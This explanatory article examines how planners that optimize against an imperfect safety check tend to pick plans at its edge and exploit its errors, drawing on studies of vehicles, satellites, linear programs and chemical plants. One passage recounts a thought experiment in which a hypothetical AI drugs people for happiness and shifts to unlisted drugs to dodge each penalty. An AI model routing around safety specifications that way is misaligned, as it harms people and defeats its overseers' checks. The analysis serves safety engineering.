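# Optimizing Against an Imperfect Safety Check: What Is Lost When Independent Checks Are Removed

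## What changes when a safety check becomes part of the planner?

A planner, or optimizer, searches through possible plans and returns the one with the highest score. Examples include driving software that compares paths through an intersection and a program that picks the cheapest pipe sizes for a city's water network. The score comes from an objective, a formula that rewards things like progress, comfort or low cost. A plan can score very well and still hurt someone, so designers usually add a safety check. This is a rule, formally called a *safety predicate*, that classifies a plan, or a state the system might enter, as allowed or not allowed.

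Designers can put the safety check outside the planner, where it inspects finished plans and stops the bad ones, or inside the search, so that the planner compares only plans the check allows. Putting it inside tends to give better plans. But safety checks contain mistakes, and when the check is part of the search, any unsafe plan it mistakenly allows becomes a candidate like any other and may have the best score.

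### Where the check and the world disagree

The *true safe set* contains the plans that are actually safe, and the *specified safe set* contains the plans that the check allows. The sets can differ in two ways. A *false acceptance* is an unsafe plan that the check allows, and a *needless rejection* is a safe plan that it rejects.

These errors have very different consequences. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) compared seven ways of computing a safety check for a small simulated car on a race track. The problem was simple enough to compute the true safe set numerically and measure both errors against it. One check had a false acceptance rate of 25.5%, and the car finished only 68 of 100 runs without a collision. The car never crashed with a neural-network check that had no measured false acceptances and a needless rejection rate of about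 37%. It also got further around the track than with any other check, so caution did not slow its progress in this case, as it usually does.

The race track also shows how easily the two sets can differ. A car can be on the track and under the speed limit but heading for a wall it no longer has room to avoid. Wang and colleagues therefore distinguish the constraint set, which contains every state that breaks no rule, from a safe set, which contains only states from which the car can keep following the rules. A designer who uses the constraint set as the check accepts every state in it, including those from which the car cannot avoid breaking a rule later.

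*Towards Safe World Models* (2026) distinguishes hazards that nobody wrote into the reward, cost or constraint from hazards that are specified but that the system's learned model underestimates. A *margin*, meaning extra distance kept from a limit to allow for error, can make up for an underestimate but not for a hazard that nobody specified. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a survey of robotic manipulation, adds less obvious ways for a plan to pass verification and still be unsafe, including out-of-date perception and missing assumptions about physical contact.

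In a simple example, a vehicle's score rises with its speed, and the true safe limit is 6.0 units. The designer can only estimate that limit, so the check uses 6.0 plus a random error. If the error is positive, the check allows some speeds above 6.0, all of which are false acceptances, and if it is negative, the check rejects some safe speeds. The example leaves out nearly everything about real vehicles, but as in many real problems, the changes that raise the score also bring the system closer to danger.

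### Three ways to arrange a planner and a check

In the plan-then-check design, the planner searches for the highest-scoring plan without regard to safety, and the check then inspects the finished plan. If the check allows the plan, the system carries it out. If not, the system needs a fallback. Da (2022), in *Comprehensive Reactive Safety*, lists the usual options for self-driving cars: return to the last plan that passed, override with a fail-safe plan, or repair the rejected one. The speeding vehicle's planner would propose the highest speed the engine can reach, the check would reject it, and the fallback would take over. Real planners usually take some account of safety. Da describes them as working under looser collision constraints, with the strict test coming afterwards. *A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning* (2025) describes the same arrangement for neural-network planners,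 in which the network generates candidate actions and a separate module filters them deterministically. Engineers call a component that replaces or corrects unsafe actions at run time a *safety filter*.

In the built-in design, the planner uses the check as a constraint during its search. It compares only plans inside the specified safe set, so the plan it returns has already passed the check and is not inspected again. The vehicle's planner would consider only speeds up to the check's limit. Pan, Lin and colleagues (2020) used this design in *Safe Planning for Self-Driving Via Adaptive Constrained ILQR*. They calculated every position a neighboring car could reach in the next half second and put those regions into the optimization as obstacles. They argued that "planning-then-verification" has to plan again after each rejection, while their planner's output is ready to execute. Their optimizer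 handles obstacles through steep penalties, so the guarantee is somewhat weaker than an absolute constraint would give. The same approach works for planners that write out a plan step by step, because the rules can remove forbidden continuations as the plan grows.

The combined design has a built-in check and still inspects the result. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, give a version for autonomous vehicles that brings the check into the search only after a first failure:

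1. A machine-learning planner proposes an action, and a simpler safety layer tests it against a set of safety constraints.
2. If the action fails, the safety layer sends the constraints back to the planner, for example the location of an obstacle that the planner missed.
3. The planner searches again under those constraints, and the safety layer tests the new action.
4. If the new action also fails, the safety layer applies its own fallback, which is controlled braking.

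Bansal and colleagues prove that the final action always satisfies the constraints, assuming the test never passes an action that breaks them. This guarantee protects against a planner that ignores or misapplies its instructions, but not against a mistake in the constraints themselves. The planner's second search and the test that follows both use the same constraints, so neither would correct a speed limit that was wrong by half a unit.

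An outside check can be more or less separate from the planner. Here, an *independent check* is one that inspects the finished plan, does not guide the search, and does not share the planner's model, data or code. Few systems have a check that meets all of these conditions.

### Why engineers build checks in

The main reason to make the check part of the planner is that a planner with no information about the check wastes a lot of effort. In *Joint Model-based Model-free Diffusion for Planning with Constraints*, Jung, Mishra and colleagues (2025) measured this in a simulated maze. They made the walls thicker than the robot's learned planner had seen in training and added a safety filter that could substitute a backup maneuver. When the planner planned first and the filter acted afterwards, the filter intervened on 52% of time steps. When the system instead generated the plan and backup maneuver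 together, favoring pairs that fit each other, interventions fell to 24% of time steps, and the share of runs that were both safe and successful rose from 90% to 94%.

That gain is modest, but it was larger when the backup maneuver was poor. When the backup could accelerate only in certain directions, plan-then-filter succeeded in about 60% of runs, and joint planning succeeded in 76% or 88%, depending on the directions. None of the methods that used the filter broke the safety rule, so the difference in success rates came entirely from how often the robot reached its goal.

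Learned controllers have the same problem. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) found, in simulation and with a small drone, that a controller performs better if it trains with its filter on, because it learns to account for the corrections. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) cites earlier reports that a controller trained without the filter may repeatedly attempt the same unsafe action. But it also gives a proof that filtering need not limit how well a controller can eventually perform.

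### Two changes that look like one

A team that moves from plan-then-check to the built-in design both adds a check to the search and removes the one outside it. Nearly all the benefits just described come from adding the check to the search, and none requires removing the outside check. Jung and colleagues, for example, kept a separate backup step after joint planning because their method encourages plans to satisfy the constraints but cannot strictly enforce them.

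Once the safety check is part of the planner, an outside check that applies the same rules almost never rejects a plan, so it can look like wasted computation and be tempting to remove. If it also uses the same data, it adds little beyond some protection against software faults. If it is independent, the lack of rejections may only mean that the planner has not yet made a mistake the outside check would catch. Safety engineers follow a general principle called *defense in depth*, which means arranging several protections so that one failure does not defeat them all.

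*Mosaic* (Le Large, Steiner and colleagues, 2026) comes close to testing what happens when a safety check is removed and nothing else changes. Its driving system has two planners that each propose a path. A shared verifier discards any path on which it predicts an at-fault collision within two seconds, and a scoring formula chooses among the remaining paths. If none remain, the car brakes hard. The scoring formula also penalizes collisions, so safety affects the choice of path even without the verifier. Removing the verifier but keeping the scoring formula raised at-fault collisions from 16 to 40 over 1,118 simulated scenarios.

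The comparison is imperfect. The emergency brake operated only after a rejection, so removing the verifier also removed the brake, and the loss of the brake accounts for some of the 24 extra collisions. The scoring formula also penalizes contact rather than prohibiting it, so a path with a grazing contact keeps most of its score. The verifier was not fully independent either, because it predicts other cars' movements with the same constant-speed forecast that one of the planners uses. Of the 16 collisions that remained with the verifier in place, Le Large and colleagues traced four to the limits of that forecast and to perception noise. Further checks with the same forecast would not have caught those four.

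### The claim under test

The case against relying on a built-in check alone has three parts:

1. Optimal plans gather at the edge of the specified safe set. (A limit that the chosen plan meets exactly, with nothing to spare, is an *active constraint*.)
2. Errors in the specification matter most at that edge, because a small mistake about where the limit lies is enough to turn a plan on the limit from safe to unsafe.
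3. Removing the outside check therefore costs more than the built-in check's average error rate suggests.

A designer would measure the "average error rate" in the last part by drawing plans at random and counting how many the check gets wrong. Most of the vehicle's possible speeds are far from 6.0, so a check with a slightly misplaced limit classifies nearly all of them correctly and looks excellent by this measure. But if the planner always chooses the fastest allowed speed, its plan always falls in the narrow band where the error determines the outcome.

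AI safety writers described a similar worry some years ago. In an example from Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an AI gives people heroin to make them happy. When programmers penalize this, its search moves on to cocaine, then to drugs that are not on the list, then to paying humans to administer the drugs. The entry limits the argument to domains too rich for anyone to list all the neighboring options, which excludes tic-tac-toe. In *Edge instantiation*, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that most objectives we might write down reach their maximum at a "weird extreme" of the solution space. "Edge" here refers to that extreme rather than to the limit of a safety check, but he also expected that banning one extreme would lead the search to another.

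Those are thought experiments. The closest direct measurement comes from *Selected-Risk Calibration for Feasibility at Returned Decisions* (Thind, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a study of optimizers that rely on a learned approximation of a safety or performance constraint. The researchers added a margin that covered the approximation's error at about 90% of randomly chosen inputs. At the decisions the optimizer returned, coverage fell below 90% in 26 of 30 runs, and in the worst run it was only 17%. The worst run is not typical, but a shortfall in 26 of 30 runs is hard to attribute to chance.

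Other results fit the claim less well. In the race-track comparison, the car crashed in 27 of 100 runs with a check whose false acceptance rate was only 2.35%, but had 14 crashes with a check whose rate was 8.5%. This shows how poorly an average error rate can predict accidents. But Wang and colleagues suspect that the crashes came from the smoothed version of the check they used while driving. That would make the crashes an engineering problem rather than a case of optimization finding the check's errors.

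*Cross-entropy optimization with prioritized constraints* (2026) gives a more direct counterexample. A planner had to steer past a forbidden disk to reach a goal. When the experimenters added random noise to its measurements of distance from the limits, the planner stopped short of the goal instead of exploiting the errors, because the noise made safe regions look unsafe. It broke the limits when the distances were exact but its motion model had the wrong speed. In that case it planned a safe arc, but the executed path violated the limits in three of five runs. The planner was probably cautious under noise because a path has to pass the check at every point, so one pessimistic error can block a route even if many other errors are optimistic. The speed example supports the claim more easily than a path with dozens of checked points does, because a single number determines the outcome.

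## Why do the best allowed plans lie at the edge of what is allowed?

For the vehicle whose score rises with its speed, the best allowed speed is exactly the check's limit. At any lower speed the vehicle has *slack*, an unused part of the limit, and the planner can raise the score by using some of it.

The same reasoning applies to plans with many parts, as long as small changes to a plan have only small effects on the quantities the check measures. If a plan has slack on every limit, the check also allows every plan close enough to it, and the planner can switch to any of those that scores better. The planner can keep improving the plan this way until a limit blocks further improvement or no small change would raise the score.

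### The Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions

The Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions express this reasoning as equations. Kuhn and Tucker published them in 1951, but Karush had already derived them in his unpublished 1939 master's thesis (Farina, 2025, *Lagrange multipliers and KKT conditions*).

Let x be a plan, written as a list of numbers, and let S(x) be its score. Each limit takes the form gⱼ(x) ≤ 0, so gⱼ is negative when the plan has slack, zero at the limit and positive beyond it. If x is the best allowed plan, there are usually numbers λⱼ, called multipliers, for which:

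- ∇S(x) = Σⱼ λⱼ ∇gⱼ(x)
- λⱼ ≥ 0 for every limit j
- λⱼ gⱼ(x) = 0 for every limit j

The symbol ∇ is the gradient, the direction in which a quantity rises fastest. The first two lines mean that the direction that improves the score is a weighted sum of directions that break limits. The third line, complementary slackness, means that any limit with slack has a multiplier of zero and drops out of the sum. If every limit has slack, the sum is zero, and the plan must be at a point where the score is flat, such as a peak. The multiplier for limit j is roughly how much the best score would rise if that limit were one unit looser.

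For the vehicle, S(v) = v and g(v) = v − c, where c is the check's limit. Both gradients equal 1, so λ = 1, and complementary slackness then requires v = c. Suppose instead that passengers are most comfortable at 4 units, so the score is −(v − 4)², and that the limit is 6. The best speed is then 4, and a small error in the limit does not change it, so the multiplier is zero. If passengers prefer 8, the best allowed speed is the limit, 6.

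The equations can fail where the edge of the allowed region has an unusual shape. In Farina's example, a planner maximizes x while keeping y at or below (1 − x)³ and both x and y at or above zero. The allowed region narrows to a sharp point at x = 1, y = 0, which is the best plan. The gradients of both active limits are vertical there, but the score's gradient is horizontal, so no multipliers satisfy the equations. The slack argument still holds, because the best plan is on the edge.

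In a linear program, the score and the limits are all weighted sums of the decision variables. The score changes at a constant rate in any direction, so it has no peak inside the allowed region, and every best plan lies on the boundary. If the region has corners and a best plan exists, at least one best plan is at a corner. A corner has at least as many independent active limits, meaning limits met exactly, as there are variables. A program with 1,000 variables therefore has at least 1,000 active limits there, although many are simple, such as a rule that a quantity cannot be negative.

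### When the best plan has slack

A safety limit can have slack at the best plan for several reasons. The score may peak inside the safe set, as with the passengers who prefer 4 units. The score may not conflict with the limit, as when a smoother route is also farther from other cars. Or another limit may stop the planner first. If the engine can only reach 5 units, an error of half a unit in a safety limit of 6 is harmless.

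The best allowed plan may also stop short of the edge when the options come in discrete steps. Water pipes come in standard diameters, so the cheapest allowed network may provide more pressure than required. In reinforcement learning, an agent can mix policies, so if the best unconstrained policy would exceed a limit on average cost, the best allowed policy meets that limit exactly.

So the best allowed plans lie at the edge of a limit when that limit conflicts with the planner's objective, ruling out plans that would score higher than any allowed one. Safety limits often do this, since designers seldom need to forbid plans that the planner would have no reason to choose.

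### Where a check can be wrong

Suppose the check estimates g(x) with an error of at most e and accepts a plan if the estimate is zero or less. A wrongly accepted plan then has a true value above zero but no greater than e, and a wrongly rejected plan has a true value between −e and zero. The check can therefore only be wrong about plans whose true value is within e of the true limit. A plan that uses up all its slack has an estimate of exactly zero, so its true value always falls in this range.

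In the speed example, suppose the error in the check's limit follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5. (A normal error has no maximum, but this one rarely exceeds 1.5.) One planner proposes speeds at random between 0 and 10, and the check accepts about 60% of them. If negative errors are counted as zero, the error averages 0.2 units, which is 2% of the range, so the check wrongly accepts about 2% of proposals. About 3.3% of the accepted plans are therefore unsafe (2% divided by 60%). Another planner always takes the highest allowed speed, so its plan is unsafe whenever the error is positive, which is half the time.

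A more accurate check does not make the speed-maximizing planner unsafe less often. If the standard deviation falls to 0.05, the random planner's share of unsafe plans drops to 0.33%, but the speed-maximizing planner's share stays at 50%. Its unsafe speeds are less dangerous, though, because they exceed the true limit by an average of 0.04 units instead of 0.4.

The random planner represents any search that has no reason to plan close to the limit, but not the plan-then-check design, whose planner also maximizes speed. The 50% comes only from the plan's position relative to the limit. With a single limit, there is only one error. A planner choosing among many plans may favor those with errors that help them pass the check, and so do worse than 50%.

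A margin reduces the risk. If the planner stays 0.5 units below the check's limit, its plan is unsafe about 16% of the time. A margin of 1.0 reduces this to 2.3%, and a margin of 1.5 to about 0.1%. Each step slows the vehicle by another half unit.

### A satellite design at its limits

Sapin, Cousin and colleagues (2026), in *Industrial Application of Multidisciplinary Design Optimization with Uncertainties*, found nearly the same numbers in an engineering problem. They optimized a pair of telecommunication satellites that share a launch, maximizing how many years the first could hold its position before running out of propellant. The design had limits on total launch mass and on each satellite's propellant load and travel time to its final orbit.

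When the optimizer ignored uncertainty, the best design had a lifetime of 20.43 years and was exactly at the limits for the first satellite's travel time and its propellant load. The researchers then varied 18 uncertain quantities, including thruster efficiency and the accuracy of the propellant gauges, and estimated the results from 10,000 simulated cases. The design exceeded the time limit in 50.45% of cases and the propellant limit in 50.30%.

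The other three limits had slack, and their estimated failure probabilities were zero. The second satellite's travel time and propellant use were about as uncertain as the first's, so more precise data cannot explain the difference. The second satellite's lifetime was fixed in advance, so using up the slack in its limits would not have improved the plan.

Sapin and colleagues then compared two remedies: a preset margin of one, two or three standard deviations on each active limit, and *reliability-based design*, which includes the uncertainty in the optimization problem and limits the probability of failure directly. Reliability-based design replaces the constraint g(x) ≤ 0 with P[g(x, Z) > 0] ≤ ε, where Z contains the uncertain quantities and ε is the largest failure probability the designer will accept.

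| Design method | Cases over the time limit | Cases over the propellant limit | Lifetime in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty ignored | 50.45% | 50.30% | 20.43 |
| Margin of 1 standard deviation | 17.70% | 16.39% | 20.08 |
| Margin of 2 standard deviations | 1.46% | 1.89% | 19.74 |
| Margin of 3 standard deviations | 0.00% | 0.01% | 19.41 |
| Reliability-based design | 0.00% | 0.26% | 20.09 |

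The failure rates with margins are close to those in the speed example, as expected when errors are roughly normal. Reliability-based design reduced lifetime by 0.34 years, compared with 1.02 years for the three-standard-deviation margin, but each optimization step took about 100 times as long.

The size of that saving is puzzling. If the errors are roughly normal, a design that exceeds a limit in only 0.26% of cases must have nearly three standard deviations of slack. A preset margin of about that size should have led the optimizer to a similar design. Perhaps propellant use varied less in the reliability-based design, or perhaps the runs with margins stopped before reaching their best designs. Either way, the 66% is weak evidence of how much is lost by using preset margins in general. The 50% failure rates are more informative, because they follow from the design being at the limit and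 should recur wherever errors are equally likely to be favorable or unfavorable.

### How far over the limit?

A failure probability does not measure how bad a failure is. In *Certifiable Risk-Based Engineering Design Optimization*, Chaudhuri, Kramer and colleagues (2021) give the example of a structure that fails when its load exceeds its strength. An excess of 0.01 kilonewtons counts the same as an excess of 100 kilonewtons. They recommend measures that reflect the size of the failure, such as the *superquantile*, which is the average of the worst outcomes, for instance the worst 1%.

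PILOT4 is a linear program with 1,000 variables and 410 constraints from NETLIB, a public collection of test problems. Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski (2009), in *Robust Optimization*, examined one constraint, which requires a weighted sum to be at least 23.387405. In the solution from CPLEX, a commercial solver, the sum equals that minimum. Many of the weights are numbers like −8.598819, which look like measurements or forecasts, so Ben-Tal and colleagues assumed that they were accurate to within 0.1%.

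They then changed the uncertain weights at random within that range 1,000 times. The solution broke the constraint with probability 0.50 and fell short by more than 150% of the required value with probability 0.18. The worst shortfall was about 450%. The book gives the mean violation as 125% of the required value, which the printed coefficients imply is the average over only the draws that broke the constraint. If the other draws count as zero, the mean is about 63%.

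Small errors have such large effects because the constraint subtracts one large number from another. At the solution, one term contributes about +104,958 and seven others together contribute about −104,935, leaving the required 23.4. If the seven negative terms all grow by 0.1%, the sum falls by 105, about four and a half times the requirement. This 105 is the error in the calculated constraint, called e in the earlier argument about where a check can be wrong. A designer who knew only that the data were accurate to 0.1% might expect a far narrower band.

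In *Robust solutions of Linear Programming problems contaminated with uncertain data*, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2000) looked for the same weakness in 90 NETLIB problems. They treated simple fractions and all coefficients in equality constraints as exact, and changed the remaining coefficients by up to 0.01%. In 13 of the 90 problems, the original solution then broke at least one constraint by more than 50% of its required value. In six of those, the violation was over 100%, and for PILOT4 it reached 210,000%.

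The other 77 problems had no violation above 50%, even though solutions to linear programs generally lie on the boundary. A plan at the edge has no slack to absorb an error, but the size of the violation depends on how sensitive the constraint is to changes in its data. The study also relies on assumed errors, because nobody knew how accurate the coefficients were.

### What it costs to step back

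Ben-Tal and Nemirovski's remedy is *robust optimization*. The designer defines an uncertainty set, a range of data that the true values might take, and the optimizer looks for the best plan that satisfies the constraints for all data in the set. If a constraint requires Σ aⱼxⱼ ≥ b and each weight aⱼ may be off by up to δⱼ, the robust version is:

Σ aⱼxⱼ − Σ δⱼ|xⱼ| ≥ b

The second sum acts as a margin whose size depends on the plan. In PILOT4 it is large at the original solution because the canceling terms are large, but the optimizer can look for another solution with smaller terms, which needs a smaller margin. This flexibility probably helps explain why protecting the NETLIB problems against errors of 0.1% made the objective worse by less than 1% in every case.

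Robust designs can sacrifice more performance than that. *Robust optimization* (Ben-Tal and Nemirovski, 2002) describes an antenna with 40 ring-shaped elements. The optimizer chooses how strongly to amplify each element, aiming for a strong signal within a narrow range of angles and as little as possible elsewhere. The ordinary optimum had an unwanted signal of 0.018, relative to a wanted signal of about 1. With random errors of up to 0.1% in the amplification, the unwanted signal rose to between 97 and 536. A robust design had an unwanted signal of 0.065 without errors, more than three times the ordinary design's, but it never exceeded 0.0657 with the same errors.

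A robust plan usually still lies on the edge of a set of allowed plans, but that set is smaller. The plan is safe if the true data fall within the uncertainty set, so the designer has to decide how large to make the uncertainty set.

del Rosario, Fenrich and Iaccarino (2018), in *Cutting the Double Loop*, studied this choice for a hollow cylinder that has to withstand a pulling force. The designer estimates the material's strength from test samples. Treating the estimates as exact produced too many cylinders that were less reliable than intended. One of the margins they propose covers the error in the estimated average strength and shrinks as the number of tests grows. At 95% confidence it is about 10 megapascals after 100 tests and 3 after 1,000, for a material with an average strength of 600. That margin alone was too small when the target was one failure in ten million.

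They also tried a method based on US aviation rules, which combines a conservative strength value with a safety factor of 1.5 on the load. It produced cylinders that were stronger than necessary for a target of one failure in 100, but too weak for a target of one in ten million. A preset margin can be too large or too small because its size isn't based on the failure probability the designer wants.

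### Hazards that nobody listed

The argument that errors lie near the edge assumes that the check measures the right quantity and gets its value only slightly wrong. If the specification omits a hazard, the error can be any size, and unsafe plans can lie anywhere in the specified safe set, even well within every listed limit. Del Rosario and colleagues accept that their margins, which cover only the uncertainty from limited data, could never replace safety factors, which must also cover "unknown unknowns."

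Optimization can still worsen a hazard it doesn't account for, because protecting against that hazard uses resources that would otherwise raise the score. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski optimized a truss, a framework of thin bars, to be as rigid as possible under one specified load for a fixed total weight. Resistance to other forces did not count toward the score. Under a different force only 1% as large, the truss's compliance, a measure of how much a structure gives way, was 17 times greater than under the specified load.

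A general safety factor would not have helped much. In this model, making every bar 1.5 times as heavy divides the compliance by 1.5, so the figure of 17 would fall only to about 11. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski instead added small forces in other directions to the problem, each up to a tenth of the main load, and optimized again. The new truss weighed the same and was only 0.24% less rigid under the main load. Under the worst of the listed forces, its compliance was 1.003 times the original truss's compliance under the main load. The original truss's compliance under the worst of those forces was over 3,360 times its compliance under the main load.

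## Does optimization pick out the check's mistakes?

A planner that maximizes speed under a single limit is unsafe half the time, but it cannot choose which error the check makes. Most planners compare many plans, and the check's error may differ from plan to plan. The highest-scoring plan that the check allows then tends to be one whose danger the check underestimates.

Suppose the vehicle can take any of ten routes, each with a true safe speed of 6.0 units. The check estimates the safe speed for each route, with independent normal errors that have a standard deviation of 0.5. The planner takes the route with the highest estimate and drives at that speed. Its plan is safe only if none of the ten errors is positive, which has a probability of 1 in 1,024.

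A safety margin also protects less when the planner has more routes to choose from. A planner that stays 1.0 units below the estimated limit is unsafe 2.3% of the time with one route and about 21% of the time with ten. In both cases the vehicle drives at the edge of what the check allows, so the extra risk comes entirely from choosing among routes whose estimated limits have different errors.

### The optimizer's curse

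Decision analysts know this effect from estimates of value, and James Smith and Robert Winkler named it the *optimizer's curse* in 2006. In their simplest example, reproduced in Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019), an analyst compares three options that are all worth 0. The analyst's estimates are right on average, with independent normal errors that have a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the analyst expects, on average, 0.85 from an option worth nothing. That average rises to 1.03 with four options and 1.54 with ten. The vehicle's errors are half as large, so with ten routes it drives 0.77 units too fast on average.

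The curse also applies when the options have different values. Let A be the option with the highest estimate and B the option that is truly best. A's estimate is at least as high as B's, and A's true value is no higher than B's, so A's error (its estimate minus its true value) is at least as large as B's. B is the best option whatever the estimates turn out to be, so its error averages zero. A's error therefore averages zero or more.

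The curse is weaker when the options really differ, because the best one is easier to identify despite the noise. The 2006 paper understated how much of the curse remains because of a simulation error. Smith and Winkler (2007) published new figures in *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"*. When the true values of three options are one standard deviation apart, the average overestimate is 0.54, rather than the original 0.22. At two standard deviations, it is 0.21 rather than 0.05. The original figure of 0.85 for equal options was correct.

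Shared errors also weaken the curse. Suppose two options are equally good, and the estimate for each is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and the analyst picks that option. If both estimates always have the same error, the chosen one is too high only half the time. A wrong assumption about tire grip would shift all ten of the vehicle's estimated limits together, so choosing among ten routes would be no more dangerous than having only one.

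Andrew Gelman (2026), in the blog post *The optimizer's curse*, points out that the curse makes the naive estimate of the decisions' value too optimistic but does not make the decisions themselves bad. Smith and Winkler's analyst loses nothing by choosing the apparent winner, since all three options are equally good. An overestimated safety limit does more harm, because the vehicle drives at the speed the estimate allows.

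Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with what the analyst expected beforehand. Suppose the designer knows that the true limits of different routes vary around 6.0 with a standard deviation of 0.5, the same as the estimation error. Bayes' rule then puts the best guess halfway between 6.0 and the estimate, so an estimated limit of 7.0 becomes 6.5. This guess is right on average even for the route the planner picks. But the planner still needs a margin, because a vehicle driving at 6.5 would exceed the true limit half the time. Ben-Haim also asks where the designer would get the necessary probabilities.

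### From estimated value to estimated safety

*Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) describes the same bias in learning agents that must keep a cost, such as the number of collisions, below a limit. These agents learn to estimate future cost, and when they are over the limit, they look for actions with low estimates. The lowest of several noisy estimates tends to be too low, so some unsafe actions with high rewards look safe.

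If the errors come from noisy measurements, more measurements can shrink them. The method in *Optimization for One, Feasibility for Most* (2026) generates 1,000 candidate solutions, tests them all on the same million random scenarios, and picks the best one that appears to satisfy the constraints often enough. Luck probably raised that candidate's measured success rate, so the rate needs a correction for the number of candidates. With a million scenarios, a standard bound that covers all 1,000 candidates at 95% confidence allows an error of only about 0.2 percentage points.

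More data of the same kind may not help if the model has the wrong form. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which a model is accurate, stable and calibrated on historical data from randomly assigned treatments. The analyst uses separate data to choose and evaluate the treatment, but optimizing it still leads to a point where the model is badly wrong. In one version, the model predicts 95% of the best possible outcome, and the true outcome is zero. Such points make up a small part of the historical data, so they have little effect on the model's average accuracy. The example concerns value, but a safety check that is accurate on average can fail in the same way.

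### Why a margin can cover random plans and miss the chosen one

Engineers often have no formula for a safety limit but can test a plan in a slow simulator. They run the simulator on a sample of plans, fit a model to the results and give the model to the optimizer as a *learned constraint*. Let h(x) be the true constraint, with h(x) ≤ 0 for safe plans, and let ĥ(x) be the learned one. The *residual* h(x) − ĥ(x) is positive where the model understates the danger.

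A *conformal margin* allows for these errors without assuming a shape for their distribution. The designer calculates the residuals of plans held out from fitting the model. With 99 such plans and a target of 90%, the margin q̂ is the 90th smallest residual. A new plan drawn in the same way is equally likely to have any rank among the 100, so its residual is at most q̂ with 90% probability. The margin is said to *cover* 90% of random plans. The optimizer uses ĥ(x) + q̂ ≤ 0 as its constraint.

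This guarantee applies to plans drawn at random, and an optimizer does not choose at random. The margin also helps determine which plan it returns, a circularity that occurs in feedback control as well. Thind and colleagues therefore define *selected risk*, the probability that the returned plan is unsafe:

R = P[h(x*(c)) > 0]

Here c is an objective drawn at random from those the system will face, and x*(c) is the plan the optimizer returns for it.

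Thind and colleagues prove that a conformal margin's coverage puts no limit on selected risk. In their example, a plan consists of two numbers, u and v, each between 0 and 1:

1. The true constraint is u + v ≤ 1. The learned constraint leaves out u and requires only v ≤ 1, so the residual is u.
2. For random plans u is uniform, so a margin with 90% coverage is about 0.9. The constraint becomes v ≤ 0.1.
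3. Every objective rewards a larger v, so the optimizer always chooses v = 0.1.
4. Some objectives also favor a small u. The optimizer then returns u = 0, and the plan is safe.
5. The others favor a large u. The optimizer returns u = 1, the sum is 1.1, and the plan is unsafe.

The selected risk is therefore the share of objectives that favor a large u, which can be anything from 0 to 100%. Raising the coverage to 99% changes the constraint to v ≤ 0.01. The plan with u = 1 still exceeds the limit, by 0.01 instead of 0.1, so the larger margin makes violations smaller but no less frequent. The constraint v ≤ 0.5, which has the right value on average, leads to the same result, so the learned constraint doesn't have to be too lenient everywhere.

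The proof shows what can happen, but it is not evidence that real objectives favor the unsafe corner. They might just as easily favor the safe corner, which would make the selected risk lower than the margin's nominal 10%.

*Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (Zheng and Jin, 2026) raises the same problem for choices among a fixed list of actions, such as medical treatments. Each treatment's range of likely outcomes may be right for 90% of patients, but the range for the treatment the doctor picks may be right less often. In an extreme case with ten treatments, each range is too optimistic, and therefore wrong, for a different tenth of patients. A doctor who picks the treatment with the most promising range could then rely on a wrong range for every patient. Zheng and Jin instead require the range to be right at the stated rate for the action that the ranges lead the decision-maker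 to choose.

Another possible fix is to give more weight to calibration plans that resemble the ones the optimizer returns. *Conformal Prediction Under Feedback Covariate Shift for Biomolecular Design* (Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues, 2022) develops a version of this for cases where a model's predictions influence which molecules researchers test next. Thind and colleagues prove that this reweighting is impossible when the learned constraint is active, meaning that the returned plans lie exactly on the boundary of the allowed region. A random plan has zero probability of landing on that boundary, so no set of weights can make the calibration plans match the returned ones.

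### Tests on three simulated plants

Thind and colleagues tested conformal margins on three systems. The learned constraints required a minimum benzene output from a methane reactor, a minimum product flow from the Williams–Otto chemical plant, and a minimum water pressure at every junction of Hanoi's water network. A simulator determined whether each returned plan actually met the requirement. The researchers did five runs for each system, with 200 objectives per run.

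| Plant | Unsafe plans without a margin | Unsafe plans with a conformal margin |
|---|---|---|
| Methane reactor | 48.8% | 48.5% |
| Williams–Otto | 36.6% | 35.2% |
| Hanoi water network | 50.7% | 48.5% |

The margins covered between 89% and 94% of random plans in these runs, but they hardly changed how often the optimizer returned an unsafe plan. In six of the 15 runs, the optimizer returned slightly more unsafe plans with the margin than without it.

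The change was small partly because the margins were small. Thind and colleagues had fitted the learned constraints to overstate the danger at most training plans, so the conformal method added little. On the methane reactor, the largest margin was 0.374, for a required output of 50. In two runs the margin was slightly negative, which loosened the constraint. The table is therefore weak evidence of what a large margin would do. More importantly, constraints designed to be cautious, with margins that covered about 90% of random plans, still allowed unsafe plans for a third to a half of the objectives.

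The objectives may also have made the problem look worse than it usually is. They seem to have come from five families, two of which were designed to steer the optimizer toward plans where the learned constraint is too lenient. These percentages are better read as stress-test results than as failure rates to expect in practice.

A separate experiment on the two chemical plants used objectives with random weights and no such steering. Coverage of the returned plans fell below 90% in 26 of 30 runs, and to 17% in the worst, but the same margin covered at least 89.5% of random plans in every run.

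To test whether coverage fell only because the returned plans were near the limit, Thind and colleagues collected random plans that were about as close to it but that the optimizer had not chosen. The margins covered 79% to 100% of these random plans. In almost every run, they covered a smaller share of the returned plans, by 12 to 70 percentage points. Nearness to the limit would have affected both groups alike, so the difference must come from which plans the optimizer chose. This comparison is the best evidence that optimization picks out a check's mistakes as well as moving plans to its limit.

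The researchers also weakened the optimizer's push toward the boundary by penalizing distance from a plan well inside the true limit. Coverage of the returned plans rose as the penalty increased, reaching 100% in 28 of the 30 runs.

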